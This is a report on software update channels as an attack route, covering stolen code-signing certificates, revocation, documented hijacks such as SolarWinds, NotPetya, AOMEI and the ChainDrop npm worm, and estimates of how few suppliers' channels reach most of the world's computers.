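Recent attackers have obtained certificates by deceiving the companies that issue them. In April 2026 someone tricked support staff at DigiCert, a large certificate authority, into opening a malicious file. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) reports that the attacker could then collect certificates that DigiCert had approved for real customers but not yet delivered. These were extended validation certificates, which involve stricter identity checks and which Windows requires for drivers.

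The security firm Expel blamed the breach on a Chinese crime group that often spreads malware through counterfeit websites, according to The Hacker News' *GoldenEyeDog Subgroup Linked to DigiCert Breach and Code-Signing Certificate Theft* (2026). The group could sign malware in the names of DigiCert's customers, but it did not gain access to their update channels. Neither account gives the number of infected machines.

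A month later Microsoft shut down Fox Tempest, a criminal service that signed malware for ransomware gangs and others. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) says the service had fraudulently obtained certificates through Artifact Signing, Microsoft's own signing service for developers. Fox Tempest's customers disguised their malware as programs such as Teams and Webex, and victims ran the fake installers themselves. Microsoft admitted in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft takes down 'Fox Tempest' cybercrime service* that Windows at first treated the malware as legitimate software.

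Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) reports damage to "thousands of machines". Even 10,000 would be fewer than one in 100,000 Windows devices. That is still enough for a ransomware gang, which can make a large income from a few hundred companies.

### Withdrawing a key

A certificate authority can revoke a certificate, which means declaring it invalid before it expires. Computers that check for revocations then stop trusting signatures made with it. Microsoft and other system suppliers can also block a certificate through an update.

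Deciding which signatures to reject is often hard. Many signatures include a timestamp from an independent service, so the authority can choose a cut-off date and leave earlier signatures valid. But the victim may not know when the theft happened. If the date is too early, legitimate programs stop working or set off warnings, and if it is too late, computers keep accepting some of the malware. Kaspersky's database had 124 harmless programs signed with the JMicron certificate, and revoking it without a cut-off date would have put all of them in doubt.

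In response to Flame, Microsoft withdrew trust from the whole family of licensing certificates, past and present, because this was the fastest way to protect most customers. It sent the change to all supported versions of Windows as an update (Microsoft, 2012), so it relied on the channel that Flame had imitated. Reavey urged customers who had not turned on automatic updates to do so immediately.

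Trust can be removed too broadly, as happened by mistake in 2026. Shortly after the DigiCert break-in, a faulty data update caused Microsoft's Defender antivirus to mistake the root certificates on which DigiCert's other certificates depend for malware, and Defender removed them from some Windows machines. DigiCert's *Certificate Management 05-04-2026* (2026) told customers that the certificates were sound and that a corrected Defender update should restore them.

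Revocation can also come late. The certificate authority revoked Realtek's certificate nearly six months after Stuxnet's makers used it to sign a driver, and a month after an antivirus firm first reported the worm.

Even after a key or signed file is revoked, some machines keep trusting it because they haven't received the revocation. In October 2026 browser makers rushed to block eight compromised keys belonging to the certificate authority eMudhra, according to The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026). The programming language Go also got an emergency update, but a program written in Go rejects the keys only after its developer rebuilds it, according to The Hacker News' *Go Issues Emergency Update Blocking Eight CA Keys Over Undisclosed Security Concerns* (2026). The developer then has to get the rebuilt program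 to its users. The same month, The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026) described an attack on diplomatic networks in Central Asia. The attackers, who already had administrator access, exploited old signed start-up files that Windows machines still trusted because they lacked the revocations.

Suppliers can replace some keys fairly easily. A browser maker can use the old key to sign one last update that makes the updater accept a new key. A phone maker can replace its platform key in a new version of the system, as Google advised in 2022, although phones that no longer receive updates will keep the old key.

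Boot Guard keys are much harder to replace. The manufacturer burns a fingerprint of its key into fuses in the computer's chipset, and nobody can change it afterwards. The security company Binarly thinks that withdrawing such a key can take years or be impossible, depending on the device. It found that Boot Guard keys leaked from Lenovo in September 2022 still worked on many devices the following year.

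### How common is signed malware?

There is no reliable figure for how many code-signing certificates are abused. *Issued for Abuse* (2018), a study of the underground trade in these certificates, explains that researchers can't find the abused ones systematically. They can scan the internet for website certificates, because websites send them to every visitor, but they see a code-signing certificate only if they obtain a file signed with it. They also have no official list of legitimate software publishers to check against. After the eMudhra compromise, Google's Chrome team searched public logs for false website certificates and found none, but there is no comparable public record of Windows code-signing certificates.

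The published counts therefore cover only certificates that somebody caught. Microsoft revoked more than 1,000 that it attributed to Fox Tempest. DigiCert revoked 60 after its break-in and tied 27 of them to the attacker. Outsiders had reported 11 of those 27 for signing malware, and DigiCert found the other 16 itself. The attacker may never have used some of the 16, but if all of them signed malware, outsiders had missed more than half of the 27. DigiCert called itself "lucky" that a researcher had contacted it about the misuse, which helped it find a second infected computer that it had overlooked for almost two weeks.

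Antivirus firms could calculate what share of the malware in their collections has a valid signature. They could not infer the share in circulation from this, because a valid signature helps malware stay out of those collections. The figure also wouldn't show how many machines were infected. Malware signed with Realtek's certificate probably reached tens of thousands of computers, while Kaspersky saw malware signed with JMicron's on two.

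### How companies protect their keys

Many companies, including Mozilla, keep important keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without releasing the key. An intruder who takes over the signing system can still have malicious files signed, but only until the company removes the intruder's access. A thief with a copy of the key could keep signing files from anywhere. The protection can fail when staff move keys from one device to another. The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026) reports that a script had exposed keys in a computer's ordinary memory during such a transfer.

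A short-lived certificate limits how long a thief can sign new files with it. Fox Tempest's certificates lasted 72 hours, but it kept obtaining more. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Disrupts Malware-Signing Service Used by Ransomware Gangs* reports that this turnover made revocation less effective. A short lifetime also does little to stop files that are already signed, because a timestamped signature normally remains valid after the certificate expires.

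A supplier can also require each release to be signed with several keys, held by different people or on different machines, so that a thief with only one key can't sign an acceptable update. Syta and colleagues found that existing ways of splitting trust typically involved three to ten computers, and they designed a system called CoSi for much larger groups. Independent witnesses would have to sign each update before the supplier could release it, and the updater would reject any file with too few signatures. In tests, CoSi collected signatures from more than 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds and combined them into a single signature small enough for an updater to check quickly.

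The witnesses could allow only one official file per version number without having to understand the code. A thief who wanted to send a doctored copy to one victim would then have to show it to the witnesses first, which would make a stolen key much less useful for secret attacks. This check would help less against an intruder who altered the code on the build server before anyone signed it, because the witnesses would see only one file and everyone would receive the same malicious update.

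## What have hijacked or faulty updates done so far?

Attackers have taken over update channels many times, and the table lists eleven of the better-known cases. Two fit the description only loosely, because the DAEMON Tools attackers altered installers on the supplier's official website, and packages from npm, a public collection of JavaScript code, reach a machine when a programmer's tools download them. Most figures for potential reach come from the suppliers, and most infection counts from security firms, which see only the machines that run their own products.

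| Channel | Date | What it could reach | What took the bad update | How long attackers served it | What they then used | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M.E.Doc | April–June 2017 | About 1 million computers | No figure | Three releases over ten weeks; NotPetya itself for a few hours | NotPetya damaged every machine it could, with or without M.E.Doc | Victims; ESET and others traced it |
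| CCleaner | August–September 2017 | About 130 million users | 2.27 million users | About four weeks | 40 computers | Morphisec |
| ASUS Live Update | June–November 2018, disclosed 2019 | No figure | 57,000 seen by Kaspersky, which estimated over 1 million | About five months | Unknown; the code looked for about 600 chosen machines | Kaspersky |
| SolarWinds Orion | From March 2020 | About 33,000 customers | Fewer than 18,000 customers | Several months | About 100 companies and nine US agencies | FireEye, a victim |
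| 3CX | March 2023 | About 600,000 customers | No figure | Several weeks | Fewer than ten machines seen by Kaspersky | Security firms, including CrowdStrike |
| Notepad++ | June–December 2025, disclosed February 2026 | No figure | No figure | Up to six months, to chosen targets | At least three organisations | Victims and the researcher Kevin Beaumont |
| eScan | January 2026 | No figure | Hundreds of machines seen by Kaspersky | About two hours | No figure | Morphisec; eScan credits its own monitoring |
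| DAEMON Tools | From April 2026 | No figure | Several thousand attempts seen by Kaspersky | About a month before discovery | About a dozen machines | Kaspersky |
| AOMEI Backupper | April–July 2026, disclosed October | No figure | No figure | Five to ten minutes at a time | No figure | ManageEngine |
| npm packages | August 2026 | About 2 billion downloads a month | No figure | No figure | No figure | Security firms, including Elastic |
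| cPGuard | November 2026 | No figure | About 2,950 servers | Just over 70 minutes | The update itself stole data from the servers | OPSShield, its maker, disclosed it |

### How much of their reach did attackers use?

Attackers tampered with a version of CCleaner, a program that clears unwanted files from Windows computers. Fewer than 2% of its users installed that version in the four weeks before a clean one replaced it, partly because the free edition did not update itself. The SolarWinds attackers reached more than half of the customers for the company's Orion software, but their code was in several releases in a row.

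The share also depends on how often a program checks for updates. The attackers who hijacked AOMEI Backupper, a Windows backup program, had three confirmed windows of 10, 6 and 5 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (2026). If every copy checked once a day at a random time, about 1.5% of them would have checked during those 21 minutes. With hourly checks, roughly 30% would have.

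In most of these cases, the attackers followed up on very few of the machines they had reached. With CCleaner, they did so on about one in 57,000. Kaspersky's *Popular DAEMON Tools software compromised* (2026) reports several thousand infection attempts in more than 100 countries through DAEMON Tools, a program for opening disk images. Only a dozen machines, belonging to retail, scientific, government and manufacturing organisations, received further malware. Kaspersky couldn't tell whether the attackers wanted to spy on these organisations or extort money from them, according to The Hacker News' *DAEMON Tools Supply Chain Attack Compromises Official Installers with Malware* (2026).

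The first-stage code was already running on the other infected machines, so the attackers could have used many more of them. The numbers are small mostly because of what the attackers wanted, and probably also because they wanted to avoid notice.

### NotPetya: a small national channel

M.E.Doc is a Ukrainian program for accounting and filing taxes. In 2017 it ran on about a million computers, fewer than one for every thousand Windows devices that Microsoft counts today. Foreign companies with offices in Ukraine used it too.

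ESET later found a backdoor in three M.E.Doc updates from April to June of that year. It collected the official registration number of each company that used the program, so the attackers could tell whose computers they had reached. On 27 June they used the update channel to deliver NotPetya. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back.

NotPetya also spread by itself. From one infected machine, it reached others through stolen passwords and Windows flaws that Microsoft had patched months earlier. A single computer with M.E.Doc could therefore expose a company's whole international network. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that the Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on one computer in its Odesa office. Maersk's chairman later said its staff had reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days. Maersk estimated its losses at up to $300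 million.

The drug company Merck and the delivery company FedEx also lost hundreds of millions of dollars each. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. The number of infected machines is much less certain. Microsoft counted fewer than 20,000 infections in the first days, which is hard to reconcile with Maersk's account, even if Maersk also reinstalled some healthy machines.

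The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, which had a motive to harm Ukraine and apparently did not mind harming others. The number of computers with M.E.Doc installed would have been a poor guide to the damage, because NotPetya did most of it after the update had run.

### SolarWinds: thousands reached, about a hundred used

Organisations use SolarWinds' Orion software to monitor their networks, and it often holds passwords for many other machines. Intruders got into SolarWinds by September 2019 and spent about six months preparing. They planted a program on the build platform that inserted their code into Orion before SolarWinds signed it, so from March 2020 customers received the code with a genuine signature.

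The code stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, then reported which organisation it had reached, so the intruders could decide whether to go further. SolarWinds told investors that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the intruders had broken into, or about one in 165 of those 18,000. SolarWinds estimated that they had broken into fewer than 100 customers.

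The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. A spy agency has little use for most of Orion's customers, and each additional break-in increases the risk of discovery. The intruders had removed their program from SolarWinds' build system by June 2020, but nobody discovered the operation until December, when the security firm FireEye found it while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools. The intruders might have stayed hidden longer if they had not broken into FireEye.

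Customers that the intruders ignored still had to pay for the clean-up. They couldn't easily tell whether anyone had used the backdoor, and CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect Orion.

### cPGuard: ten hours from first probe to bad update

The attack on cPGuard, a security suite for Linux web hosting servers, was much faster. According to *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026), the attacker registered with cPGuard's maker, OPSShield, under a false identity on 1 November, then installed a free trial to study how the program communicated with the company. An hour and a half later, the attacker turned to OPSShield's billing portal and within minutes could run commands on the portal's server. The attacker then began copying the records of about 7,900 customers.

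Between 02:04 and 02:09 UTC on 2 November, the attacker uploaded eight fake versions of cPGuard to the company's update storage. Over the next 70 minutes or so, about 2,950 servers installed the fake update and ran it as root, a rate of around 40 a minute.

The update was a short script that collected login keys, passwords in scrambled form, cloud storage keys and administrators' command histories, and left a hidden way back into the server. OPSShield at first reported that the script had sent all this data to the company's own licensing server, where the attacker could pick it up later. If so, the traffic would have looked fairly normal, since cPGuard contacts that server anyway.

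OPSShield used the same update channel to send a clean version that removed the hidden entrance, but this could not undo the theft of passwords and keys. One hosting server can hold hundreds of websites, so the organisations put at risk may far outnumber the affected servers.

OPSShield attributed the attack's speed to AI tools, which it said let attackers read unfamiliar code and write custom tools "in hours instead of weeks". That is plausible, but the ten hours alone don't prove it. A skilled person could write a short script in an afternoon, and might have prepared before the first visible probe. OPSShield also didn't yet know how the attacker had obtained the key to its update storage, so it could not say which part of the work an AI might have done.

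### Missing signature checks

Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates* describes a more selective attack on Notepad++, a free text editor popular with programmers. Suspected Chinese state hackers broke into the server that hosted its website in June 2025. They lost access to the server in September, but kept stolen credentials that could have let them redirect update requests until 2 December. Until late 2025, the editor's updater did not check that downloaded files were genuine. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of three victims, all with interests in East Asia.

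AOMEI's program had a similar weakness. It compared each download with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents, but the expected checksum came from the same unsigned file that listed what to download. An attacker who edited that file could change both the download and its expected checksum. The students at Amherst had shown the danger of unsigned updates with McAfee's Mac product twenty years earlier.

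The evidence on signatures is less clear for the attack on eScan, an Indian antivirus product. According to The Hacker News, intruders used one of eScan's regional servers to send out a malicious update for about two hours on 20 January 2026. Kaspersky described the signature on the malicious file as fake and invalid. But Infosecurity Magazine reported that the security firm Morphisec thought the attackers had signed their files with a compromised eScan certificate. *When Security Software Becomes the Threat*, by a third firm, Dream, links the update to an eScan certificate but says it was invalid in some checks.

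A signature copied from a genuine eScan file could explain all three descriptions, because it would contain the right certificate but fail a proper check. In that case, eScan's software apparently ran a file it should have rejected. If Morphisec is right, the attackers also had eScan's signing key or could use its signing system.

The malware then stopped eScan from receiving further updates, so the supplier, unlike OPSShield, could not repair its customers' machines through its own update channel. Customers had to contact the supplier for a fix.

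### How the AOMEI attackers stayed hidden

The AOMEI attackers changed files on the company's servers for a few minutes and then restored the originals, so anyone who inspected the servers afterwards found only genuine files. Google's investigators had never before seen a hijacked channel tampered with so briefly, according to Google Cloud's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026).

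Luck played a large part in the discovery. *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* (Santharam, Kumar D and Somasundaram, 2026) reports that ManageEngine's security agent recorded AOMEI Backupper installing a remote-control program on two unrelated customers' machines on 28 May. Both customers had set the agent to log suspicious activity without blocking it, and one raised the alarm ten days later. AOMEI suggested that somebody had altered the files in transit. ManageEngine rejected this because the two machines were in different countries and had both downloaded the files over encrypted connections to AOMEI's own servers, according to *AOMEI Backupper servers hijacked for minutes at a time to push backdoor* (Help Net Security, 2026).

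ManageEngine's researchers got clean files when they first checked those servers. They kept checking, and on 16 July they caught a malicious version that disappeared within minutes. According to *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates* (Martin and Greig, 2026), AOMEI said it found traces of the intrusion only after learning the exact time. By 20 October it had still not identified or notified the customers whose machines were infected.

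### One npm account, hundreds of packages

On 4 August 2026, attackers took over the GitHub account of a programmer who maintains keyv, a small data-storage package that many other programs use. They added a worm, which researchers call ChainDrop, that stole passwords and access tokens from machines that installed the package. If the worm found a token for publishing on npm, it copied itself into every other package that the token's owner could update.

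In this attack, unlike the others, the worm moved from one supplier's channel to the next. It started with 11 packages and reached 440, according to SecurityWeek's *Over 400 NPM Packages Infected in ChainDrop Supply Chain Attack*. Signatures did not stop the worm. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400+ npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* cites the security firm Aikido, which found that the bad versions had passed through GitHub's normal release system and carried valid proof of their origin.

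SecurityWeek reports more than 2,200 malicious versions, while ITPro reports 1,381, perhaps from an earlier count. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* puts the monthly downloads of the affected packages at over 1.3 billion, while Aikido puts them at two billion. These download figures are a poor guide to the number of machines, because software companies' build systems download the same packages each time they assemble a program, and the monthly totals mostly cover clean versions from before the attack.

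### The CrowdStrike outage as an unplanned test

In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update accidentally disabled millions of office machines at once through a single channel. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices crashed, fewer than 1% of those running Windows, according to Doan and Day (2024) in *The worst IT catastrophe ever*. Emergency phone lines failed, airlines delayed or cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed procedures, and trading slowed in several markets.

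Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had $5.4 billion in direct losses. That is more than $600 for every machine that crashed, and these companies owned only some of those machines, so their average loss per machine was higher. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its losses at $500 million.

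A small share of the world's Windows devices crashed, but many of them were in hospitals, banks and airlines, where a failure does a lot of harm. Some organisations lost most of their computers at once, including spares, because all of them ran the same agent. If the same number of crashes had been spread randomly across the world's Windows devices, a hospital with 2,000 PCs would have lost about ten and kept operating.

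Recovery was slow because the agent runs in the kernel. Many machines crashed again each time they started, before they could download the corrected file, so staff had to repair them by hand. Encrypted machines often also needed a recovery key, and some organisations had stored those keys on servers that had crashed too. Delta's flights took days to return to normal because its crew-scheduling system had fallen far behind.

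An attacker with the same access could have done worse. CrowdStrike soon withdrew the file and told customers how to remove it, and nearly all of the affected machines were working again within about ten days. The crash left most of their data intact. If the update had wiped the disks, as NotPetya in effect did, many organisations would have had to rebuild their systems from any backups that survived.

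### What the known cases leave out

Most of the known attackers wanted secrets from a few organisations or passwords they could use or sell. NotPetya did enormous damage, but its makers were aiming at one country. None of the attackers in these cases seems to have tried to take and keep control of as many machines as possible. The small numbers of machines they used are therefore weak evidence of how many an attacker with wider aims could use.

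The known cases are also a biased sample of all hijacked updates, because they include only those that somebody noticed, and quiet attacks are easier to miss than destructive ones. Some attackers also avoid the machines most likely to expose them. The eScan malware sent nothing further to machines with certain analysis tools or security products, including Kaspersky's, and AOMEI's attackers used a similar test. Counts from a security firm's customers will miss the machines that an attacker spared, although the firm may still see the first stage of the attack. Google's investigators think AOMEI's attackers probably had more attack windows than the three they confirmed.

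The main servers of Windows Update, Apple's system software, Android and Chrome are not publicly known to have ever sent out a malicious release. Flame imitated Windows Update from inside its victims' networks, and the malicious apps in Google's and Apple's stores came from outside developers. Automatic updates have existed for more than twenty years, so the lack of a known case is some evidence that such a release is hard to achieve. It is stronger evidence against a mass attack than against a selective one, because a bad update sent to a dozen machines for five minutes could easily have escaped notice.

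## How many channels would an attacker need to reach most machines?

An attacker would probably need only one company's channels to reach most ordinary computers. Microsoft's channels reach most of the PCs in the world's homes and offices, and probably most of those in government departments too. Google's channels alone reach somewhat more than half of phones, and Google's and Apple's together reach more than four in five. These figures are estimates that depend partly on assumptions, because nobody publishes the data needed to calculate them exactly.

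### Why shares don't add up

The coverage of a set of channels is the share of a group of machines on which at least one of those channels can run code. In a school with 100 computers, of which 80 run Windows and 70 have Chrome, Windows Update has a coverage of 80% and Chrome's channel has 70%. Adding the two gives an impossible 150%, because it counts the many computers that have both twice.

If channel A reaches a share *a* of the machines and channel B a share *b*, their combined coverage is *a* + *b* minus the share that has both. Suppliers rarely publish that overlap, but it has limits. If every machine with the smaller channel also has the larger one, the smaller one adds nothing. If the two overlap as little as possible, the shares simply add up until they reach 100%. So:

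max(*a*, *b*) ≤ combined coverage ≤ min(*a* + *b*, 100%)

The combined coverage falls between these limits if the two channels are independent, meaning that machines with A are as likely as others to have B. The share of machines with neither channel is then (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), so the combined coverage is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

Suppose Windows runs on 57% of desktop computers and Chrome on 68%. Together they cover between 68% and 100%. If Chrome is equally common on Windows and non-Windows computers, 43% × 32%, or about 14%, have neither, and the two together cover the other 86%.

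The same reasoning works for any number of channels, but the limits soon become too wide to be useful. Five channels that each reach 40% of machines could together reach 40% if they are all on the same machines, 92% if they are independent, or 100% if they are spread out.

### How much do Windows and Chrome overlap?

TechnologyChecker's breakdown of Cloudflare traffic by operating system provides some evidence for this pair. Chrome has 68.9% of the traffic from Windows, 69.2% from Linux, 57.9% from Macs and all of it from ChromeOS, the system on Google's Chromebook laptops. Its share on Windows is almost the same as its share of all desktop traffic, 67.9%. Measured by traffic, Chrome use is therefore very nearly independent of running Windows, and 86% is a fair answer to the example.

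The example's 57% for Windows is out of date. Linuxiac reported it as Statcounter's figure for June 2026, but Statcounter later corrected it, according to Windows Latest. An article carried by Fast Feed gives the corrected figure as 72%. Windows already had 72% of the identified page views, so the correction may only have excluded the unidentified ones. With 72% for Windows, the limits are 72% and 100%, and the answer for independent channels rises to 91%.

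Even the corrected example is only an illustration, because both numbers are shares of web traffic rather than computers. Chrome's share of computers is probably higher than its share of traffic, because unused copies generate no traffic but still update themselves. If Chrome were on 80% of computers, the pair would cover 94%. But some of the traffic counted as Chrome's comes from browsers that Google doesn't update.

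### What a second channel adds

A second channel's total coverage matters less than how many machines it reaches that the first one missed. A copy of Wikipedia's *Usage share of operating systems* on the Krisyotam wiki gives Windows 71% of desktop and laptop use, Apple's system 16%, Linux 4% and ChromeOS 2%, with 8% unidentified. Excluding the unidentified share, Windows has about 76%, Apple's system 17%, Linux 4% and ChromeOS 2%. Combining this mix with Chrome's share on each system gives Chrome 67.7% of all desktops, which closely matches the 67.9% that Cloudflare measured directly.

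| Channel | Desktop coverage alone | Added after Windows Update |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Update | 76% | – |
| Edge, on Windows | About 76% | Nothing |
| Chrome | 68% | 15 points |
| Apple system software | 17% | 17 points |

Chrome's update channel reaches four times as many computers as Apple's, but it adds slightly fewer new ones to those Windows Update already reaches, because most computers with Chrome are Windows PCs. Picking the largest channels is therefore a poor way to find the smallest set that covers most machines.

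### Channels or owners?

Windows Update, the Defender antivirus, Edge, Office and Intune are five channels, but Microsoft owns them all. The first four are on a large share of the same Windows PCs, and Intune is on many of those in offices, so an attacker who already had Windows Update would reach very few more machines through the others.

Which count is more useful depends on the attacker. Someone who breaks into the build system of a single product controls one channel. A government that can give the company orders, or an intruder who gets into systems that several products share, might control all five.

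The extra channels add less reach than they seem to, because Edge's channel alone reaches nearly every Windows PC. They matter more because they give an attacker alternatives. If each of the five channels had an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance of at least one being compromised would be 4.9%.

Counting by owner also adds some machines. Office and Edge for Mac use Microsoft's own updater, so Microsoft can run code on many Macs, which Windows Update doesn't reach.

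### Estimates for four groups

The table gives a central estimate for each group, with a range in brackets. Each column lists the owners that together reach the most machines.

| Group | One owner | Two owners | Three owners | Five owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer computers | Microsoft: 82% (74–88%) | Microsoft and Google or Apple: 94% (92–96%) | Microsoft, Google, Apple: 99% (98–99%) | The same and two Linux suppliers: over 99% |
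| Phones | Google: 58% (51–65%) | Google and Apple: 84% (80–88%) | The same and one Chinese phone maker: 88% (84–91%) | The same and three Chinese phone makers: 94% (92–95%) |
| Office machines | Microsoft: 93% (88–97%) | Microsoft and Google: 98% (96–99%) | Microsoft, Google, Apple: over 99% | Over 99% |
| Government machines | Microsoft: 79% (66–92%) | Microsoft and Google: 83% (72–94%) | The same and the largest domestic supplier: 89% (82–96%) | The same and the three largest domestic suppliers: 94% (90–98%) |

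All of these figures assume that every machine with a product takes its updates. Apart from that, each group has its own assumptions.

Windows runs on 70–80% of consumer computers and macOS on 15–22%. These ranges come from figures for all desktops, because the published shares don't separate home computers from office ones. At a guess, between a fifth and a half of home Macs have Microsoft software with its own updater. On each system, the share of computers with Chrome equals Chrome's share of web traffic.

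**Phones.** Only control of the operating system or the app store counts here. If ordinary apps counted too, Google would also reach most iPhones, though only inside the sandbox. The Krisyotam wiki gives Android 72% of phones and Apple 28%, but those shares come from web traffic and are probably a poor guide to China. The estimates use them only for the rest of the world, give or take four points. The estimates also assume that China has 15–25% of the world's phones, that Apple made 22% of those, that five Chinese makers split the rest equally, and that Google's channels reach none of those five makers' phones.

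The **office machines** row rests mostly on assumptions: that 80–90% of office computers run Windows, that 8–15% are Macs, and that 50–90% of those Macs have Microsoft software. *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) calls Windows dominant on personal and government networks but gives no share for either. TechnologyChecker's traffic data offers one weak clue. Edge's share of traffic falls by about a third at weekends, while Chrome's hardly changes. This suggests that Edge is mostly a work browser and that Chrome is about as common at work as at home. But the figures include phones, so they can't show what is on an office PC.

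Between 5% and 25% of the world's government computers run domestic systems that no American company can update. The rest resemble office machines. The largest domestic supplier has 40% of the domestic systems, and the largest three have 70%. These figures are also guesses, and the shares vary widely between governments. Microsoft's coverage is probably above 90% in most Western governments but may be close to zero in some Chinese ministries.

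### Which assumptions would change the answer?

The estimate that one owner can reach most computers is hard to overturn by changing the mix of systems. Microsoft would reach fewer than half of government computers only if about 46% of them ran domestic systems. The phone estimate is easier to overturn. If China had more than about 31% of the world's phones, or if Android's share elsewhere were below about 62%, Google alone would no longer reach most phones.

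The assumption that every machine takes the update matters more. In the browser study that Schneier summarised, the share of Firefox users on the latest version never passed 80%. If 80% of the machines in each group installed a malicious update before somebody stopped it, Microsoft's channel would still reach about 66% of consumer computers. Google's would reach only 46% of phones, so an attacker would also need Apple's to reach most phones.

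Past hijacks reached between under 2% and more than half of a program's users, so the assumed 80% may be too high. Microsoft's channel would cover less than half of consumer computers if fewer than 61% of those it serves installed the update. The install rate could easily be the limiting factor for an attacker who could serve a bad update for only a few hours. Using a second owner's channel as well would help only a little because it would have the same problem.

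Which company reaches the most phones also varies by country. By TechnologyChecker's traffic figures, Google alone would reach about 91% of phones in India through Android. Apple alone would reach about 63% of phones in the United States and a narrow majority in Britain and Japan.

### All machines together

By their suppliers' own counts, there are 1.6 billion Windows devices, 2.5 billion Apple devices of all kinds, and at least 3 billion Android devices. On the assumptions above, there are also about 0.8 billion phones in China that neither Google nor Apple can update, and about 0.1 billion computers with Linux or ChromeOS. The total is roughly 8 billion machines.

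Microsoft reaches only about a fifth of these machines through Windows. Google reaches around 55%, because it can update Android phones as well as Chrome, which is on most PCs. Google and Apple together reach about 83%, and adding Microsoft brings the total to 90%.

Google reaches most machines only if a browser counts the same as an operating system. Excluding Chrome on other companies' computers brings Google's coverage below 40%, and then no single owner reaches most machines. Google and Apple together would still reach about two-thirds.

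### How many substitutes are there?

Several owners besides Microsoft and Google also reach many machines, and an attacker who failed with one could try another. Counting only the fewest owners an attacker needs can obscure these alternatives.

Suppose Microsoft's channels were perfectly secure, and that Chrome is on 68% of office computers, Adobe's Acrobat Reader on 50% and Zoom on 40% (the last two shares are invented for this example). If the three are independent, about 90% of office computers have at least one of them. They are probably not independent, since an employer that installs one of these programs is more likely to install the others. The true figure would then be lower, but it could not be below Chrome's 68%, so an attacker could still reach most office computers through Google's channel alone.

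Protecting Microsoft's update channel would therefore not be enough to stop an attacker from reaching most office computers. Google's channel would need the same protection, and so would the channels of smaller suppliers if some combination of them covered more than half of those computers.

### How does this compare with published measures?

*Redefining Resilience* (2024), by the security ratings firm SecurityScorecard and the consultancy McKinsey, is the source of the best-known figures. It found that 15 companies account for 62% of technology products and services, and 150 account for 90%. One or two companies could reach most machines, which may seem odd when it takes 15 to reach 62%.

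SecurityScorecard used an automated tool to detect the suppliers of about 12 million organisations. It ranked the suppliers twice, by number of customers and by number of products detected, and merged the top of the two lists into a group of 150. These 150 suppliers accounted for 90% of all product detections and 85% of the customer relationships.

A supplier's share of detected products can be far smaller than the share of machines it can reach. If every laptop in an office has the same ten programs, each from a different company, each company has 10% of the products but can run code on 100% of the laptops. SecurityScorecard's figure could therefore be accurate and still be very weak evidence of how many machines suppliers can reach.

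The detection method is also a problem. IT Brew (2024) reports that the data come from scans of devices accessible from the internet. These scans are good at finding web servers and remote access systems, but they can't reach most laptops, which sit behind an office or home router. Many of the products the scans do detect, such as web hosting, don't let their suppliers run code on the customer's PCs.

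SecurityScorecard variously describes the 62% as a share of "all products and services", of the "measurable market share" and of the "global external attack surface". Resilient Cyber's *Systemic Concentrated Cyber Risks* (2024), a newsletter article on the CrowdStrike outage, repeats the claim about all products and services without explaining how SecurityScorecard counted them. SecurityScorecard also sells the monitoring it recommends in response, though this matters less than what it counted.

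According to a press release on Business Wire, 20% of the world's 2,000 largest companies use a thousand or more products. An attacker targeting one particular company might get in through any of its small suppliers. But a supplier with a few thousand customers adds almost nothing for an attacker who wants to reach most of the world's machines.

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which Geer and colleagues propose using for technology too. You square each company's market share in percentage points and add the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Geer and colleagues describe markets above 2,500 as very concentrated. The desktop shares above give about 6,100, and the worldwide split of 72% Android to 28% Apple gives about 6,000.

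The index works reasonably well for operating systems, because a computer normally runs one at a time, but it fails for programs that share a machine. Three operating systems that each run on a third of computers would score 3,333. Three programs that are all installed on every computer would get the same score, because each has a third of the installations. An intruder in one of the companies could reach a third of the computers in the first case and all of them in the second.

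It can also make a dangerous market look safe. IDC's 2022 revenue shares for security agents give a score below 1,000, which economists would consider unconcentrated, but one of those vendors, CrowdStrike, caused a worldwide outage two years later. Geer and colleagues also define concentration more loosely, to include decision-making power as well as money and users. This definition is closer to push authority, but they don't measure it.

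Spending is an even worse guide to a vendor's reach. Resilient Cyber notes that Microsoft receives about 3% of the US government's IT budget. Yet Microsoft came first in GAO's survey of federal agencies, and its operating system probably runs on the great majority of their desktops.

Geer and colleagues cite a formal model from 2008 in which malware authors who want the largest return ignore Macs until Macs make up about a sixth of the market, assuming that Macs and PCs are equally easy to attack. Macs now have roughly that share. An attacker would still not need a second channel, for Macs, to reach a majority of computers, but would need one to reach nearly all of them.

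### What the count leaves out

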